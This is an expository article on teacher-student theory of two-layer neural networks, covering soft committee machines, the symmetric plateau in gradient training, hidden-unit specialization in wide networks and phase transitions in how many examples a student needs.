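# When a student network recovers its teacher's internal structure rather than mimicking its outputs

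## Teacher and student networks, and what it means to recover a teacher

In a teacher-student setup, one neural network, the teacher, labels the data, and another, the student, learns from those labels. Theorists use this setup as a model of learning because they know exactly what the student has to learn, and can compare the teacher's weights with the student's. Comparing outputs alone can miss important differences, since a student can produce nearly the same outputs as its teacher while none of its internal units corresponds to any of the teacher's. Under other conditions, which statistical physicists have worked out for simple networks, each student unit comes to match one teacher unit, a change they call specialization.

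Engineers also train networks on other networks' outputs for practical reasons. In distillation, a student (usually a smaller network) learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained teacher. These outputs are often soft labels, which give the teacher's probability for every class rather than only its top answer. In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model learns from labels produced by a less capable supervisor. In both cases, engineers can check whether the outputs agree, but it is much harder to tell what else the student has picked up from the teacher.

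### The setup

A neural network uses hidden units to turn an input, a list of numbers, into an output. Each hidden unit multiplies every number in the input by its own weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function. A two-layer network then combines the results of its hidden units into the output. A unit's weights form a vector with as many entries as the input, so we can picture the unit as an arrow in the space of inputs. The unit's total is large for inputs that point the same way as the arrow and zero for inputs at right angles to it.

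The theorist picks the teacher's weights, usually at random, and freezes them. Each component of an input is an independent random draw with mean zero and variance one. The teacher computes a label for each input. The student starts from random weights and computes its own output, and gradient descent then shifts each of its weights slightly in the direction that reduces the squared difference between that output and the label. Training uses the labels but never the teacher's weights. The measure of success is the generalization error. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs over all of input space, with a conventional factor of one half. In practice, researchers measure it by testing the student on fresh inputs.

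Many of the exact results concern the soft committee machine, a two-layer network in which every hidden unit feeds the output with a fixed weight of one, so that only the first layer learns. In 1995 Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, wrote the output of a student with $K$ hidden units as

$$\sigma(\xi)=\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(J_i\cdot \xi),\qquad g(x)=\mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt{2}),$$

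where $\xi$ is the input, $J_i$ is the weight vector of unit $i$, and $g$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Their teacher has the same form, with $M$ units and weight vectors $B_n$. Details vary from paper to paper. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, divide the sum by $\sqrt{K}$ and replace the S-curve with the ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone.

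To compare two units, take the scalar product of their weight vectors. This is their overlap, and it measures how far they respond to the same input direction. Saad and Solla write $R_{in}=J_i\cdot B_n$ for the overlap of student unit $i$ with teacher unit $n$, $Q_{ik}$ for the overlaps among student units and $T_{nm}$ for those among teacher units. For random inputs with many components these numbers are all one needs to compute the error. The totals inside the units then follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, the overlaps are its covariances, and covariances fix such a distribution completely. For the S-curve the result is

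$$\epsilon_g=\frac{1}{\pi}\Big\{\sum_{i,k}\arcsin\frac{Q_{ik}}{\sqrt{1+Q_{ii}}\sqrt{1+Q_{kk}}}+\sum_{n,m}\arcsin\frac{T_{nm}}{\sqrt{1+T_{nn}}\sqrt{1+T_{mm}}}-2\sum_{i,n}\arcsin\frac{R_{in}}{\sqrt{1+Q_{ii}}\sqrt{1+T_{nn}}}\Big\}.$$

The sum over student pairs measures the size of the student's output, the sum over teacher pairs measures the size of the teacher's output, and the subtracted sum measures how closely the two outputs vary together. A student with two hidden units and 784 inputs has 1,568 adjustable weights, but its error depends only on seven overlaps (four with the teacher and three within the student) and the teacher's own overlaps, which are fixed.

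A teacher and a student with two units each are enough to show the main possibilities. In this example, the teacher's vectors have length one and are perpendicular.

| Student | Overlaps of student unit 1 with teacher units 1 and 2 | Overlaps of student unit 2 with teacher units 1 and 2 | Generalization error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights zero | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.333 |
| Both units along the teacher's average | 0.41, 0.41 | 0.41, 0.41 | 0.012 |
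| Units matched in order | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Units matched in swapped order | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

Physicists adopted this setup because they could analyze a network as they would a material, describing its many interacting parts by a few averages, such as overlaps. Hopfield's 1982 model of memory had already tied simple networks to the theory of disordered magnets. At the end of the decade, Elizabeth Gardner and others calculated how many random input-label pairs a perceptron, a network with a single unit, can store. With continuous weights it can store two pairs per weight, as Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) recount in *Neural networks*. Random labels follow no rule, but labels generated by a teacher follow one whose complexity the theorist can set. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, trace the introduction of a teacher to the perceptron as well.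 It led to exact learning curves, some with abrupt transitions at a critical amount of data. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) reports that the work had almost no impact on machine learning at the time and that physicists largely abandoned it in the late 1990s. Interest returned with deep learning.

### Three grades of success

Zdeborová and Krzakala define the student's task generally as inferring the hidden values the teacher used to generate the data. Generalization error is a weaker criterion because it compares only outputs. It helps to name the different things a student might achieve.

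*Imitation* means low output error on inputs like those in training, whatever the student's internals. *Functional recovery* means the student gives the teacher's output on every possible input. *Structural recovery* means the student's hidden units match the teacher's one for one, up to relabelling and other changes that leave the function the same. Structural recovery implies functional recovery, which implies imitation, but the reverse implications need further argument. Denker, Schwartz and colleagues drew similar distinctions in *Large Automatic Learning, Rule Extraction, and Generalization* (1987), which defines memorization, generalization and rule extraction separately. They also warned that a network with more resources than its task needs does not arrive at the symmetric, simple solutions that people seem to prefer.

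A lookup table that lists every training input with its label reproduces the teacher perfectly on those inputs but gives no answer for any others. This is imitation in the narrowest sense. When inputs are random and continuous, a new one is never on the list, so training error is a poor guide to performance on new inputs. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) gives the example of addition, where a network could learn the rule or store a long list of sums. In the paper's model, a teacher labels most of the examples and the rest get random labels, so the evaluator can score recall of the random labels separately from use of the rule on new inputs. The same network may do well on both measures.

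Real networks can come close to being lookup tables. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) assigned random labels to the images in CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, and trained 20 networks on them from different starting weights. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either set. So 20 students can agree on the training inputs and still compute 20 different functions. The comparison with a lookup table is inexact because networks needed to see each randomly labelled image fewer times to memorize it when the training set held more of them, whereas a true lookup table would gain nothing from unrelated entries.

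A student may also memorize before it generalizes. In one set of runs in *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), a student trained on a teacher's outputs at first had the same accuracy as control students trained on inputs shuffled within each class. It generalized to the teacher's function only later.

The student whose two units both point along the average of the teacher's two is a harder case, because it does well on new inputs. Saad and Solla calculated that each unit of such a student settles at about 0.41 times the sum of the teacher's two vectors, and their formula gives an error of 0.0116 for two units. A student that always outputs zero, the best constant answer, has an error of 0.333. The averaged student therefore removes more than 96 per cent of that error, although neither of its units resembles one teacher unit more than the other. Afanah and Rosenow describe such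 units as carrying "only averaged information about the teacher".

It does not have the teacher's function either. Both student units respond only to the sum of the teacher units' totals. Take one input on which those totals are 1 and 1, and another on which they are 3 and −1. The sum is 2 both times, so the student's output is 1.17 both times. The teacher's outputs are 1.37 and 0.31, because the S-curve flattens the 3 far more than the −1. Totals that lie so far apart turn up in roughly one random input out of 200, and for that reason they hardly affect the average. A low generalization error is compatible with large mistakes on uncommon inputs. An error of exactly zero would be another matter: Gaussian inputs can fall anywhere and the outputs vary smoothly, so two such networks with zero error agree everywhere. (Gradient training tends to linger near this averaged student, on what physicists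 call the symmetric plateau.)

Whether a student loses accuracy by averaging the teacher's weight vectors depends on the activation function. If the units were linear, each passing on its total unchanged, a student with both weight vectors set to the average of the teacher's two would give the teacher's output on every input. Its units would still match neither teacher unit, so this would be functional recovery without structural recovery. This is consistent with a remark by Gabrié and colleagues that specialization requires non-linear hidden units.

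### Why recovery stops at relabelling

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so if student unit 1 has the weights of teacher unit 2 and student unit 2 has those of teacher unit 1, the output is the same on every input as if the units had matched in order. No number of labels could distinguish the two arrangements, so recovery cannot require a particular one. With $K$ units there are $K!$ equivalent arrangements, which is more than 3.6 million for ten units. The student's random starting weights help determine which one it reaches. Some activation functions and output layers allow further changes that leave the function intact, such as rescaling a unit's incoming weights and compensating at its output.

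Any measure of structural recovery has to allow for this. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) study networks whose number of hidden units grows in proportion to the number of inputs. They consider every way of pairing student units with teacher units and report the pairing with the largest sum of overlaps (or of powers of the overlaps).

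Zhou and colleagues find that early in training, a wide student learns the teacher's weights only up to a rotation, which mixes the units with one another. The student's overlaps with individual teacher units remain tiny, on the order of one over the square root of the number of inputs. Its error still falls because it has learned a quadratic approximation of the teacher's function, and the quadratic part of that function depends on a combination of weights that rotation doesn't change. Relabelling the units would leave the whole function unchanged, but rotation changes its finer parts, so a student that knows the weights only up to a rotation has only an approximation of the function.

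### Students smaller and larger than their teacher

A student can recover its teacher only if some setting of its weights reproduces the teacher's outputs exactly. Physicists call such a task realizable. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) covers both realizable and unrealizable rules. When student and teacher are soft committee machines with the same number of units, the task is realizable because the student's weights can equal the teacher's.

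This no longer holds when the student has fewer units than the teacher ($K<M$). Saad and Solla found that the error left at the end of training is then roughly proportional to the number of missing units, $M-K$. The part of the teacher that the student cannot represent may act like noise. *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Sporre, 1995) showed this for networks with binary weights and outputs, where learning from a larger teacher is equivalent to learning from a teacher of the student's own size through Gaussian noise. As the teacher grows without limit relative to the student, the noise hides the rule completely and the student can only memorize each example, as the lookup table does.

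A student with more units than its teacher ($K>M$) has a realizable task. If its units are S-curves, it can match the teacher's units one for one and set the leftover weights to zero. Goldt and colleagues describe the surplus units as trying to specialize to teacher units that do not exist. Structural recovery in this case has to mean that every teacher unit has a matching student unit and that the remaining student units together add nothing to the output. Those remaining units can be nonzero individually, since two units with opposite weight vectors cancel on every input, whichever direction they point in. A student that computes exactly the teacher's function can therefore contain units that correspond to nothing in the teacher.

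## How gradient training moves from imitation to one-to-one matching

Gradient descent usually takes a soft committee machine to the averaged student first. Training then stalls, often for most of the run, until the units separate and each matches one teacher unit. Biehl and Schwarze introduced equations that describe this process in *Learning by on-line gradient descent* (1995), and Saad and Solla extended them the same year to any number of hidden units.

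### From weights to overlaps

Training here is online, which means that the student uses each example once, adjusts its weights and moves on to a fresh one. For an input $\xi$ with $N$ components, write $x_i=J_i\cdot\xi$ for the total inside student unit $i$ and $y_n=B_n\cdot\xi$ for the total inside teacher unit $n$. One step of gradient descent changes the student's weights by

$$\Delta J_i=\frac{\eta}{N}\,\delta_i\,\xi,\qquad \delta_i=g'(x_i)\Big[\sum_{n}g(y_n)-\sum_{j}g(x_j)\Big],$$

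where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The bracket is the teacher's output minus the student's. The factor $g'(x_i)$ is the slope of the activation function at the unit's current total, so a unit on the flat part of its curve hardly moves.

Multiplying this step by $B_n$ gives the change in an overlap with the teacher: $R_{in}$ moves by $\eta\,\delta_i y_n/N$. For an overlap between two student units both vectors move, which adds a product term containing $\xi\cdot\xi$, and that is close to $N$ for inputs of unit variance. Every overlap therefore changes by an amount of order $1/N$ per example. It takes about $N$ examples to shift one noticeably, and by then the accidents of individual examples have averaged out. If $\alpha$ is the number of examples divided by $N$, the overlaps obey

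$$\frac{dR_{in}}{d\alpha}=\eta\langle\delta_i y_n\rangle,\qquad \frac{dQ_{ik}}{d\alpha}=\eta\langle\delta_i x_k+\delta_k x_i\rangle+\eta^2\langle\delta_i\delta_k\rangle,$$

with angle brackets for the average over inputs.

These equations close on themselves. The overlaps fix the joint distribution of the totals, so the averages on the right depend on nothing else. Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, work them out for the S-curve. All those linear in $\eta$ have the form

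$$\langle g'(u)\,v\,g(w)\rangle=\frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac{C_{vw}(1+C_{uu})-C_{uv}C_{uw}}{(1+C_{uu})\sqrt{(1+C_{uu})(1+C_{ww})-C_{uw}^2}},$$

where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the totals of three units and each $C$ is the overlap of the two units in its subscript. For three student units and three teacher units there are 15 equations, however many inputs the networks have. Goldt and colleagues were among those who later proved that such equations become exact as the number of inputs grows.

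### Three student units and three teacher units

Saad and Solla followed a student with three units learning from a teacher with three units, at a learning rate of 0.1. The teacher's weight vectors were perpendicular and had length one. The student's squared weight lengths started at random values between 0 and 0.5. All its other overlaps started below $10^{-12}$, as they would with a very large number of inputs.

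The error falls quickly at first. When the student's weights are close to zero, the equations give every overlap $R_{in}$ between a student unit and a teacher unit the same growth rate, about $0.45\eta$. All three student vectors therefore turn toward the sum of the three teacher vectors.

As the student's output grows, it cancels more of the teacher's output in the bracket, and the growth slows to a stop. To find where, suppose that every student-teacher overlap equals $R$ and every student-student overlap, including each unit's overlap with itself, equals $Q$. For a small learning rate the $\eta^2$ term drops out, and the equations shrink to two. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, write them out for networks with rescaled outputs. In Saad and Solla's scaling they are

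$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha}=\frac{2\eta}{\pi(1+Q)}\left\{\frac{1+Q-KR^2}{\sqrt{2(1+Q)-R^2}}-\frac{KR}{\sqrt{1+2Q}}\right\},$$

$$\frac{dQ}{d\alpha}=\frac{4\eta K}{\pi(1+Q)}\left\{\frac{R}{\sqrt{2(1+Q)-R^2}}-\frac{Q}{\sqrt{1+2Q}}\right\}.$$

At rest both brackets are zero. Dividing one condition by the other gives $Q=KR^2$, and substituting this back gives $(2K-1)Q^2+(2K-2)Q-1=0$. The only positive root is

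$$Q^*=\frac{1}{2K-1},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad R^*=\frac{1}{\sqrt{K(2K-1)}}.$$

For three units the student-student overlaps are 0.2 and the student-teacher overlaps about 0.26. In the formula for the generalization error, every arcsine that involves a student unit now equals $\arcsin(1/2K)$, which leaves

$$\epsilon_g^*=\frac{K}{\pi}\Big\{\frac{\pi}{6}-K\arcsin\frac{1}{2K}\Big\}=0.0203\quad\text{for }K=3.$$

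A student with zero weights has an error of $K/6$, or 0.5. As with the two-unit student, about 96 per cent of that error disappears before any unit specializes.

| State of the three-unit student | Overlap with the teacher unit it will match | Overlap with each other teacher unit | Overlap between two student units | Generalization error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
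| Symmetric plateau | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.200 | 0.0203 |
| Units beginning to separate | 0.358 | 0.208 | 0.193 | 0.0192 |
| End of training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The share of the error that remains on the plateau is

$$\frac{\epsilon_g^*}{K/6}=1-\frac{6K}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{2K}.$$

The plateau error is 3.5 per cent of the error of a student with zero weights for two units, 4.1 per cent for three and just under 4.5 per cent for ten. As the number of units $K$ grows, $\arcsin(1/2K)$ approaches $1/2K$ and the share tends to $1-3/\pi$, about 4.5 per cent. Richert and colleagues get the same limit with their scaling, where the plateau error tends to $1/6-1/(2\pi)\approx0.0075$ and a student with zero weights has an error of $1/6$.

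The number $3/\pi$ is the fraction of the variance in a unit's output that the best straight-line fit to the S-curve explains when the unit's total is a standard Gaussian variable. When $K$ is large, the student's weight vectors on the plateau are short, so its totals stay small and its units operate on the nearly straight middle of their curves. Such a student has learned what a linear regression on the teacher's outputs would find. It misses the other 4.5 per cent of the variance, which comes from the units' curvature and is the only part that distinguishes one teacher unit from another.

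### Why training stalls, and how it gets free

The plateau student has the lowest error possible for a function that depends only on the sum of the teacher's three totals. Among inputs with the same sum, the teacher's outputs vary, and the student outputs exactly their average. This follows from averaging the S-curve over the spread of each total around a third of the sum, and it holds for any $K$. To improve, the student's units must respond to something other than the sum, so they must become different from one another.

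But the symmetric state is unstable. Saad and Solla linearized the equations around it and found the direction in which the student moves away from it. Each student unit's overlap with one teacher unit rises by a small amount $r$, its overlaps with the other $K-1$ teacher units each fall by $r/(K-1)$, and the overlaps among the student units do not change. Feedback in the equations causes this instability. The pull of teacher unit $n$ on student unit $i$ contains the factor $1/\sqrt{2(1+Q)-R_{in}^2}$, which grows with their overlap $R_{in}$, so a student unit that overlaps slightly more with one teacher unit is pulled slightly more strongly toward it.

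This movement does not change the error to first order. On the plateau, the error has the same slope with respect to every student-teacher overlap, so raising one by $r$ and lowering the others by $r$ in total has no first-order effect. By the third row of the table, each student unit overlaps 1.7 times as much with its own teacher unit as with either of the others, but the error has fallen only from 0.0203 to 0.0192. It would therefore be hard to tell from the outputs alone whether a student has begun to specialize.

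The lead $r$ grows exponentially, as $e^{\eta\alpha/\tau}$, with

$$\tau=\frac{\pi}{2K}(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2}.$$

For three units $\tau$ is 21.7, so the lead grows with a time constant of $21.7/\eta$. For many units $\tau$ approaches $2\pi K$. In the same linearized equations, if the three units are identical, a deviation from the plateau values shrinks with a time constant of about $0.9/\eta$. The student therefore reaches the averaged state about 25 times faster than it can leave, and the error curve is flat in between.

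The length of the plateau also depends on the initial asymmetry. At a learning rate of 0.1, making that asymmetry ten times smaller adds about 500 to $\alpha$, the number of examples per input component. On this estimate, growth from $10^{-12}$ to 0.1 takes an $\alpha$ of about 5,500. With 1,000 inputs, the random starting overlaps would be nearer 0.03, and growth to 0.1 would take an $\alpha$ of only about 250. Saad and Solla's very symmetric start therefore makes the plateau longer than it would be in a network of ordinary size.

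Once the units have separated, the student converges comparatively quickly. Each dominant overlap rises to 1, the secondary ones fall to 0, the student's own units become perpendicular to one another, and the error decays exponentially to zero. The student has then recovered the teacher's structure, up to the labelling of the units. It can reach this perfect solution only if the learning rate is below a maximum, which is about $\sqrt{3}\,\pi/K$ by Saad and Solla's formula (roughly 1.8 for three units).

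### What makes the plateau longer or shorter

Under the averaged equations, a student that starts perfectly symmetric never specializes. Real training escapes because the randomness of individual examples breaks the symmetry in a finite network. Barber, Saad and Sollich (1996), in *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks*, calculated these fluctuations and found them largest at the onset of specialization, when a small fluctuation can determine which student unit will match which teacher unit. The more symmetric the start, the longer the plateau and the less reliable the averaged equations. In their example of two student units and one teacher unit, a near-symmetric start needed 2,000 times as many inputs as an asymmetric one before the finite-size correction to the error fell below 10 per cent. The plateau disappeared in the same example when they broke the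 symmetry with a penalty that pushed the student's weight vectors into a fixed order of length.

A higher learning rate $\eta$ shortens the plateau. Saad and Solla found that the plateau's length is inversely proportional to $\eta$ when $\eta$ is small. A higher rate also makes the error during the plateau somewhat larger, because larger steps leave each student vector with a random component at right angles to all the teacher's vectors. If that component has squared length $\Delta$, the three-unit student's error rises by about $0.81\Delta$.

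ReLU units behave similarly up to a point. In *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, Citton, Richert and Biehl solved the equations for two student and two teacher units at any learning rate. As the rate increased to about 1.22, the plateau became shorter but its error rose. Just above that value, the error increased for a while as examples accumulated, which doesn't happen with S-shaped activation functions. Beyond 1.26 the weights grew without limit, so the rates that remove the plateau are only slightly lower than those that make training fail.

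The plateau also lasts longer when the teacher's units are nearly alike, because the student has more difficulty telling them apart. Inoue, Park and Okada (2002), in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, varied the angle between two teacher vectors and found that the plateau's length grew roughly as the inverse cube of the angle, so halving the angle makes the plateau about eight times longer. They then replaced ordinary gradient descent with natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how much a change in the weights alters the student's output. Near the symmetric state, the angle between the two student vectors grows under ordinary descent at a rate proportional to the angle, which is tiny. Under natural gradient descent it grows at a rate proportional to one over the angle, so the student leaves the symmetric state quickly,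 and almost no plateau appeared for any of their teachers. Since both methods used the same kind of examples, the delay comes from the training rule as well as the task. However, natural gradient descent takes a lot of computation and requires knowledge of how the inputs are distributed.

All of these results assume inputs that vary equally in every direction. Real data vary far more in some directions than in others, and the variances typically fall off as a power law. Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, gave the inputs such a spectrum and increased the number of distinct variances from 1 to 64, with two units in each network. The plateau shrank until it disappeared, but the student's final approach to the teacher slowed from an exponential to a power law. Structured data therefore made specialization start sooner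 and finish later. This means specialization can occur without a long flat stretch in the learning curve.

### Wide networks

Saad and Solla's method tracks every pair of units, which becomes hopeless when there are hundreds. Zhou and colleagues, whose networks have $k$ hidden units in proportion to $d$ inputs, follow the distribution of the overlaps instead. Their starting point is to split the activation function into simpler pieces:

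$$\sigma(z)=\sum_{\ell\ge0}\frac{\mu_\ell}{\ell!}\,\mathrm{He}_\ell(z),\qquad \mathrm{He}_1=z,\quad \mathrm{He}_2=z^2-1,\quad \mathrm{He}_3=z^3-3z,\;\ldots$$

These Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated with one another when $z$ is Gaussian, so the mean squared error splits into one term for each degree:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\ell}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\big(Q_\ell^{00}-2Q_\ell^{01}+Q_\ell^{11}\big),\qquad Q_\ell^{ab}=\frac1k\sum_{i,j}\big(\Omega_{ij}^{ab}\big)^\ell.$$

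Here $\Omega_{ij}^{ab}$ is the overlap of unit $i$ in network $a$ with unit $j$ in network $b$, where 0 stands for the teacher and 1 for the student.

The student learns the linear part first, after on the order of $d/\eta$ examples. That part depends only on the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, so the student learns only that sum, much as on Saad and Solla's plateau. The quadratic part follows after about $d^2/\eta$ examples. It depends on the weights only through the matrix $W^{\mathsf T}W$, where $W$ holds the weight vectors as rows, so this collective stage determines the weights only up to a rotation. S-curves such as tanh are odd functions and have no quadratic part, so their training goes straight from the linear stage to specialization.

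Networks with purely quadratic units can reproduce their teacher's outputs exactly without matching its units one to one. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) applies Saad and Solla's equations to such networks with a small number of hidden units. These students also pass through a plateau, where their overlaps with the teacher are close to zero, and the overlaps then grow exponentially. Extra student units speed up this growth only modestly. Training ends at the solution closest to the starting weights within a continuous family of zero-error solutions, where the student's units are generally rotated mixtures of the teacher's. Leaving a plateau therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the student's units have specialized.

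Most activation functions also contain Hermite terms of degree three or higher, which the student still has to learn. In Zhou and colleagues' account, the lowest-degree term among these drives specialization. They call its degree $r$, which is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU, since ReLU has no odd terms beyond the linear one.

Their estimate of the time needed follows the largest overlap $\omega$ that a student unit has with any teacher unit. Once the linear and quadratic parts are in place, this overlap grows with each example by about

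$$\frac{2r\eta\varepsilon^2}{kd}\,\omega^{r-1},\qquad \varepsilon^2=\frac{\mu_r^2}{r!}.$$

On Saad and Solla's plateau the growth was proportional to the lead itself. Here it is proportional to the overlap squared or cubed, and the overlap starts out very small, at about $\sqrt{\log k/k}$, the largest of $k$ random values. Almost all the time therefore goes on the first part of the climb. Adding it up gives a specialization time, counted in examples, of

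$$\tau_{\mathrm{GF}}\sim\frac{k^2}{\eta\varepsilon^2}\Big(\frac{k}{\log k}\Big)^{r/2-1}$$

for a fixed learning rate. This ignores the noise in individual steps. The noise tends to shrink the overlap, and to keep it from winning, the learning rate may have to come down as the network gets wider. At the largest rate that this argument allows, the time becomes

$$\tau_{\mathrm{spec}}\sim\frac{k^{r}}{(\log k)^{r-2}}.$$

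| Activation function | $r$ | Examples at a fixed learning rate | Examples at the largest rate the noise allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 3 | $k^{5/2}/(\log k)^{1/2}$ | $k^3/\log k$ |
| ReLU | 4 | $k^3/\log k$ | $k^4/(\log k)^2$ |

The number of weights grows only as $k^2$, so in every case a wider network needs more examples per weight before its units specialize, and the collective stage lasts longer.

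In simulations at a fixed learning rate of 0.1, with up to 560 units and as many inputs, the onset followed the fixed-rate formula for values of $r$ from 3 to 6. Zhou and colleagues had expected a worse result from the noise estimate, and they explain the difference by what they call quadratic shielding. A single example disturbs the student's weights mostly through the linear and quadratic parts of its function, even though the student has already learned those parts. These disturbances spoil the match there, but training corrects them quickly, long before specialization. Only disturbances that leave the linear and quadratic parts intact build up, and they are much weaker, with variance that scales as $\varepsilon^4$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$. For ReLU, this allows a learning rate about 75 times higher and cuts the specialization time by the same factor, without changing the power of $k$.

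The derivation assumes that the repair is fast enough to confine the weights, which gradient descent does not guarantee at each step. In a test of this assumption, 16 copies of a student started from the same weights and trained on different streams of examples. The copies' overlaps drifted apart by an amount that scaled as $\varepsilon^2$ over short intervals and as $\varepsilon^4$ over longer ones. This is good support for the mechanism, though the test covered only networks with 100 units and 100 inputs.

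Specialization in a wide ReLU network can also go wrong. A ReLU is the sum of two functions, $z/2$ and $|z|/2$, and the second is the same for $z$ and $-z$. A student unit can therefore match the $|z|/2$ part of a teacher unit's output while its weight vector points in the opposite direction. In the simulations, some units aligned with their teacher units and others anti-aligned, depending on the signs of their starting overlaps. With output weights fixed at one, the student cannot compensate, so its error stays above zero even though each of its units lies along the line of one teacher unit. Students with tanh units don't get stuck this way. Some of their units point in opposite directions for a time and cancel each other, but eventually all of them align.

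The role of $r$ resembles that of the information exponent, which Ben Arous and colleagues introduced for teachers with a single unit. The information exponent is the degree of the activation function's first nonconstant Hermite term. When it is above 2, online training needs about $d$ to the power of the exponent minus one examples to find the teacher's direction, ignoring logarithmic factors. Tanh and ReLU both have a linear part, so their information exponent is 1 and a single teacher unit is easy to find. With many units, the linear part reveals only their sum, so the student cannot match individual units until the term of degree $r$ takes effect. Training also needs more examples, by a factor of $k$, than it would for a single unit with information exponent $r$, because the student must pick out one teacher unit among many and each contributes very little to the output.

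The information exponent's predictions and the formula for the specialization time both assume that every training step uses a new example. Zhou and colleagues consider this close to how large language models are trained, since most of their inputs are used only once or twice. The assumption fits image classifiers less well, because they are trained on the same images many times. Other researchers have shown that a two-layer network that reuses its examples can learn some directions with an information exponent above 2 that it would learn only slowly in a single pass. Nobody has yet worked out the specialization time of a wide network trained this way.

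## How many examples recovery needs

Online training assumes an unlimited supply of examples, but real training sets are finite. When a student reuses the same $P$ examples, longer training may not help, because the labels may not contain enough information to distinguish the teacher's units. Theorists measure the amount of data by the sample ratio, the number of training examples divided by the number of adjustable weights. They have calculated the ratio at which the units of a typical trained student stop averaging the teacher's units and start to match them one for one.

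### Counting the students that fit

Physicists consider every possible student at once instead of following one through training. In 1998 Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, gave each setting of the student's weights a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta P\epsilon_t}$, where $\epsilon_t$ is the training error and $1/\beta$ is the training temperature, the noise level of the learning process. At a high temperature, students that fit the data poorly still have a substantial share of the probability, while at zero temperature only the best-fitting students have any. Gradient descent with the right amount of random noise visits weight settings with these probabilities if it runs long enough.

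The next step is to sort the students by their overlaps. Suppose that each student unit has overlap $R$ with its own teacher unit and $S$ with each of the others. The difference $\Delta=R-S$ measures specialization, and it is zero for an averaged student. Specialized students have lower errors, but averaged students are far more numerous, since a weight vector that must point in one particular direction has much less room. Biehl and colleagues fixed the length of every weight vector and took the limit of high temperature, with enough examples to compensate for the noise. Training error and generalization error are then equal. For a large number $K$ of S-curve units and a much larger number $N$ of inputs, their equations reduce to

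$$\frac{\beta F}{NK}=\tilde\alpha\,\epsilon_g(\Delta)-\frac12\ln(1-\Delta^2),\qquad \epsilon_g(\Delta)=\frac13-\frac{1-\Delta}{\pi}-\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

Here $\tilde\alpha$ is the sample ratio multiplied by $\beta$, and $F$ is the free energy. The logarithm comes from the number of students with a given $\Delta$. Each such group has probability $e^{-\beta F}$, and $F$ is proportional to $N$, so the group with the lowest free energy has almost all the probability when there are many inputs. A phase transition occurs when a small increase in data changes which group has the lowest free energy.

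For small $\Delta$, specialization lowers the error by only $\Delta^3/(24\pi)$, while the logarithm raises the free energy by $\Delta^2/2$. Because a cube shrinks faster than a square as $\Delta$ approaches zero, a slight enough specialization always raises the free energy, however large $\tilde\alpha$ is, but a strong specialization can lower it. At $\tilde\alpha=61.0$ a second minimum of the free energy appears, at $\Delta\approx0.6$. At 69.1 it becomes as deep as the minimum at zero. The typical student then jumps from $\Delta=0$ to $\Delta\approx0.76$, and its error drops from 0.0150 to 0.0089.

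Physicists call a jump like this a discontinuous transition. In a continuous one, $\Delta$ would grow smoothly from zero once the data passed the threshold. The distinction matters in practice because a discontinuous transition leaves metastable states. Above 69.1, the averaged state is no longer the lowest minimum of the free energy, but it is still a local minimum, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point. To leave it, a student would have to pass through intermediate values of $\Delta$ with a higher free energy. This barrier grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so the time a noisy search needs to cross it grows exponentially.

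Small networks show both kinds of transition. With two units, specialization starts from zero at $\tilde\alpha=23.7$ and grows as the square root of the distance from that point, so the learning curve has a kink but no jump. With three or more units, the transition is discontinuous. For five units, the specialized state appears at $\tilde\alpha=44.3$ and becomes the stable one at 46.6, while the averaged state remains as a metastable state until 62.8. Biehl and colleagues traced the difference to symmetry. In a two-unit student, swapping the unit labels turns $\Delta$ into $-\Delta$ without changing the output, so the student can specialize in either direction equally well. With three units, no relabelling reverses the sign of $\Delta$.

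For large $K$ the averaged state remains locally stable up to $\tilde\alpha=4\pi K$. Specialization is therefore favoured once there are on the order of $NK/\beta$ examples, but removing the averaged state takes on the order of $NK^2/\beta$. The online equations of Saad and Solla imply similar scaling, since at the largest usable learning rate their student needs on the order of $NK^2$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to leave the plateau.

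In *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019) later corrected one detail by showing that when the averaged state disappears, a state with $R<S$ replaces it, in which each student unit overlaps least with one teacher unit. This state also generalizes poorly, and it persists as a trap for all larger training sets.

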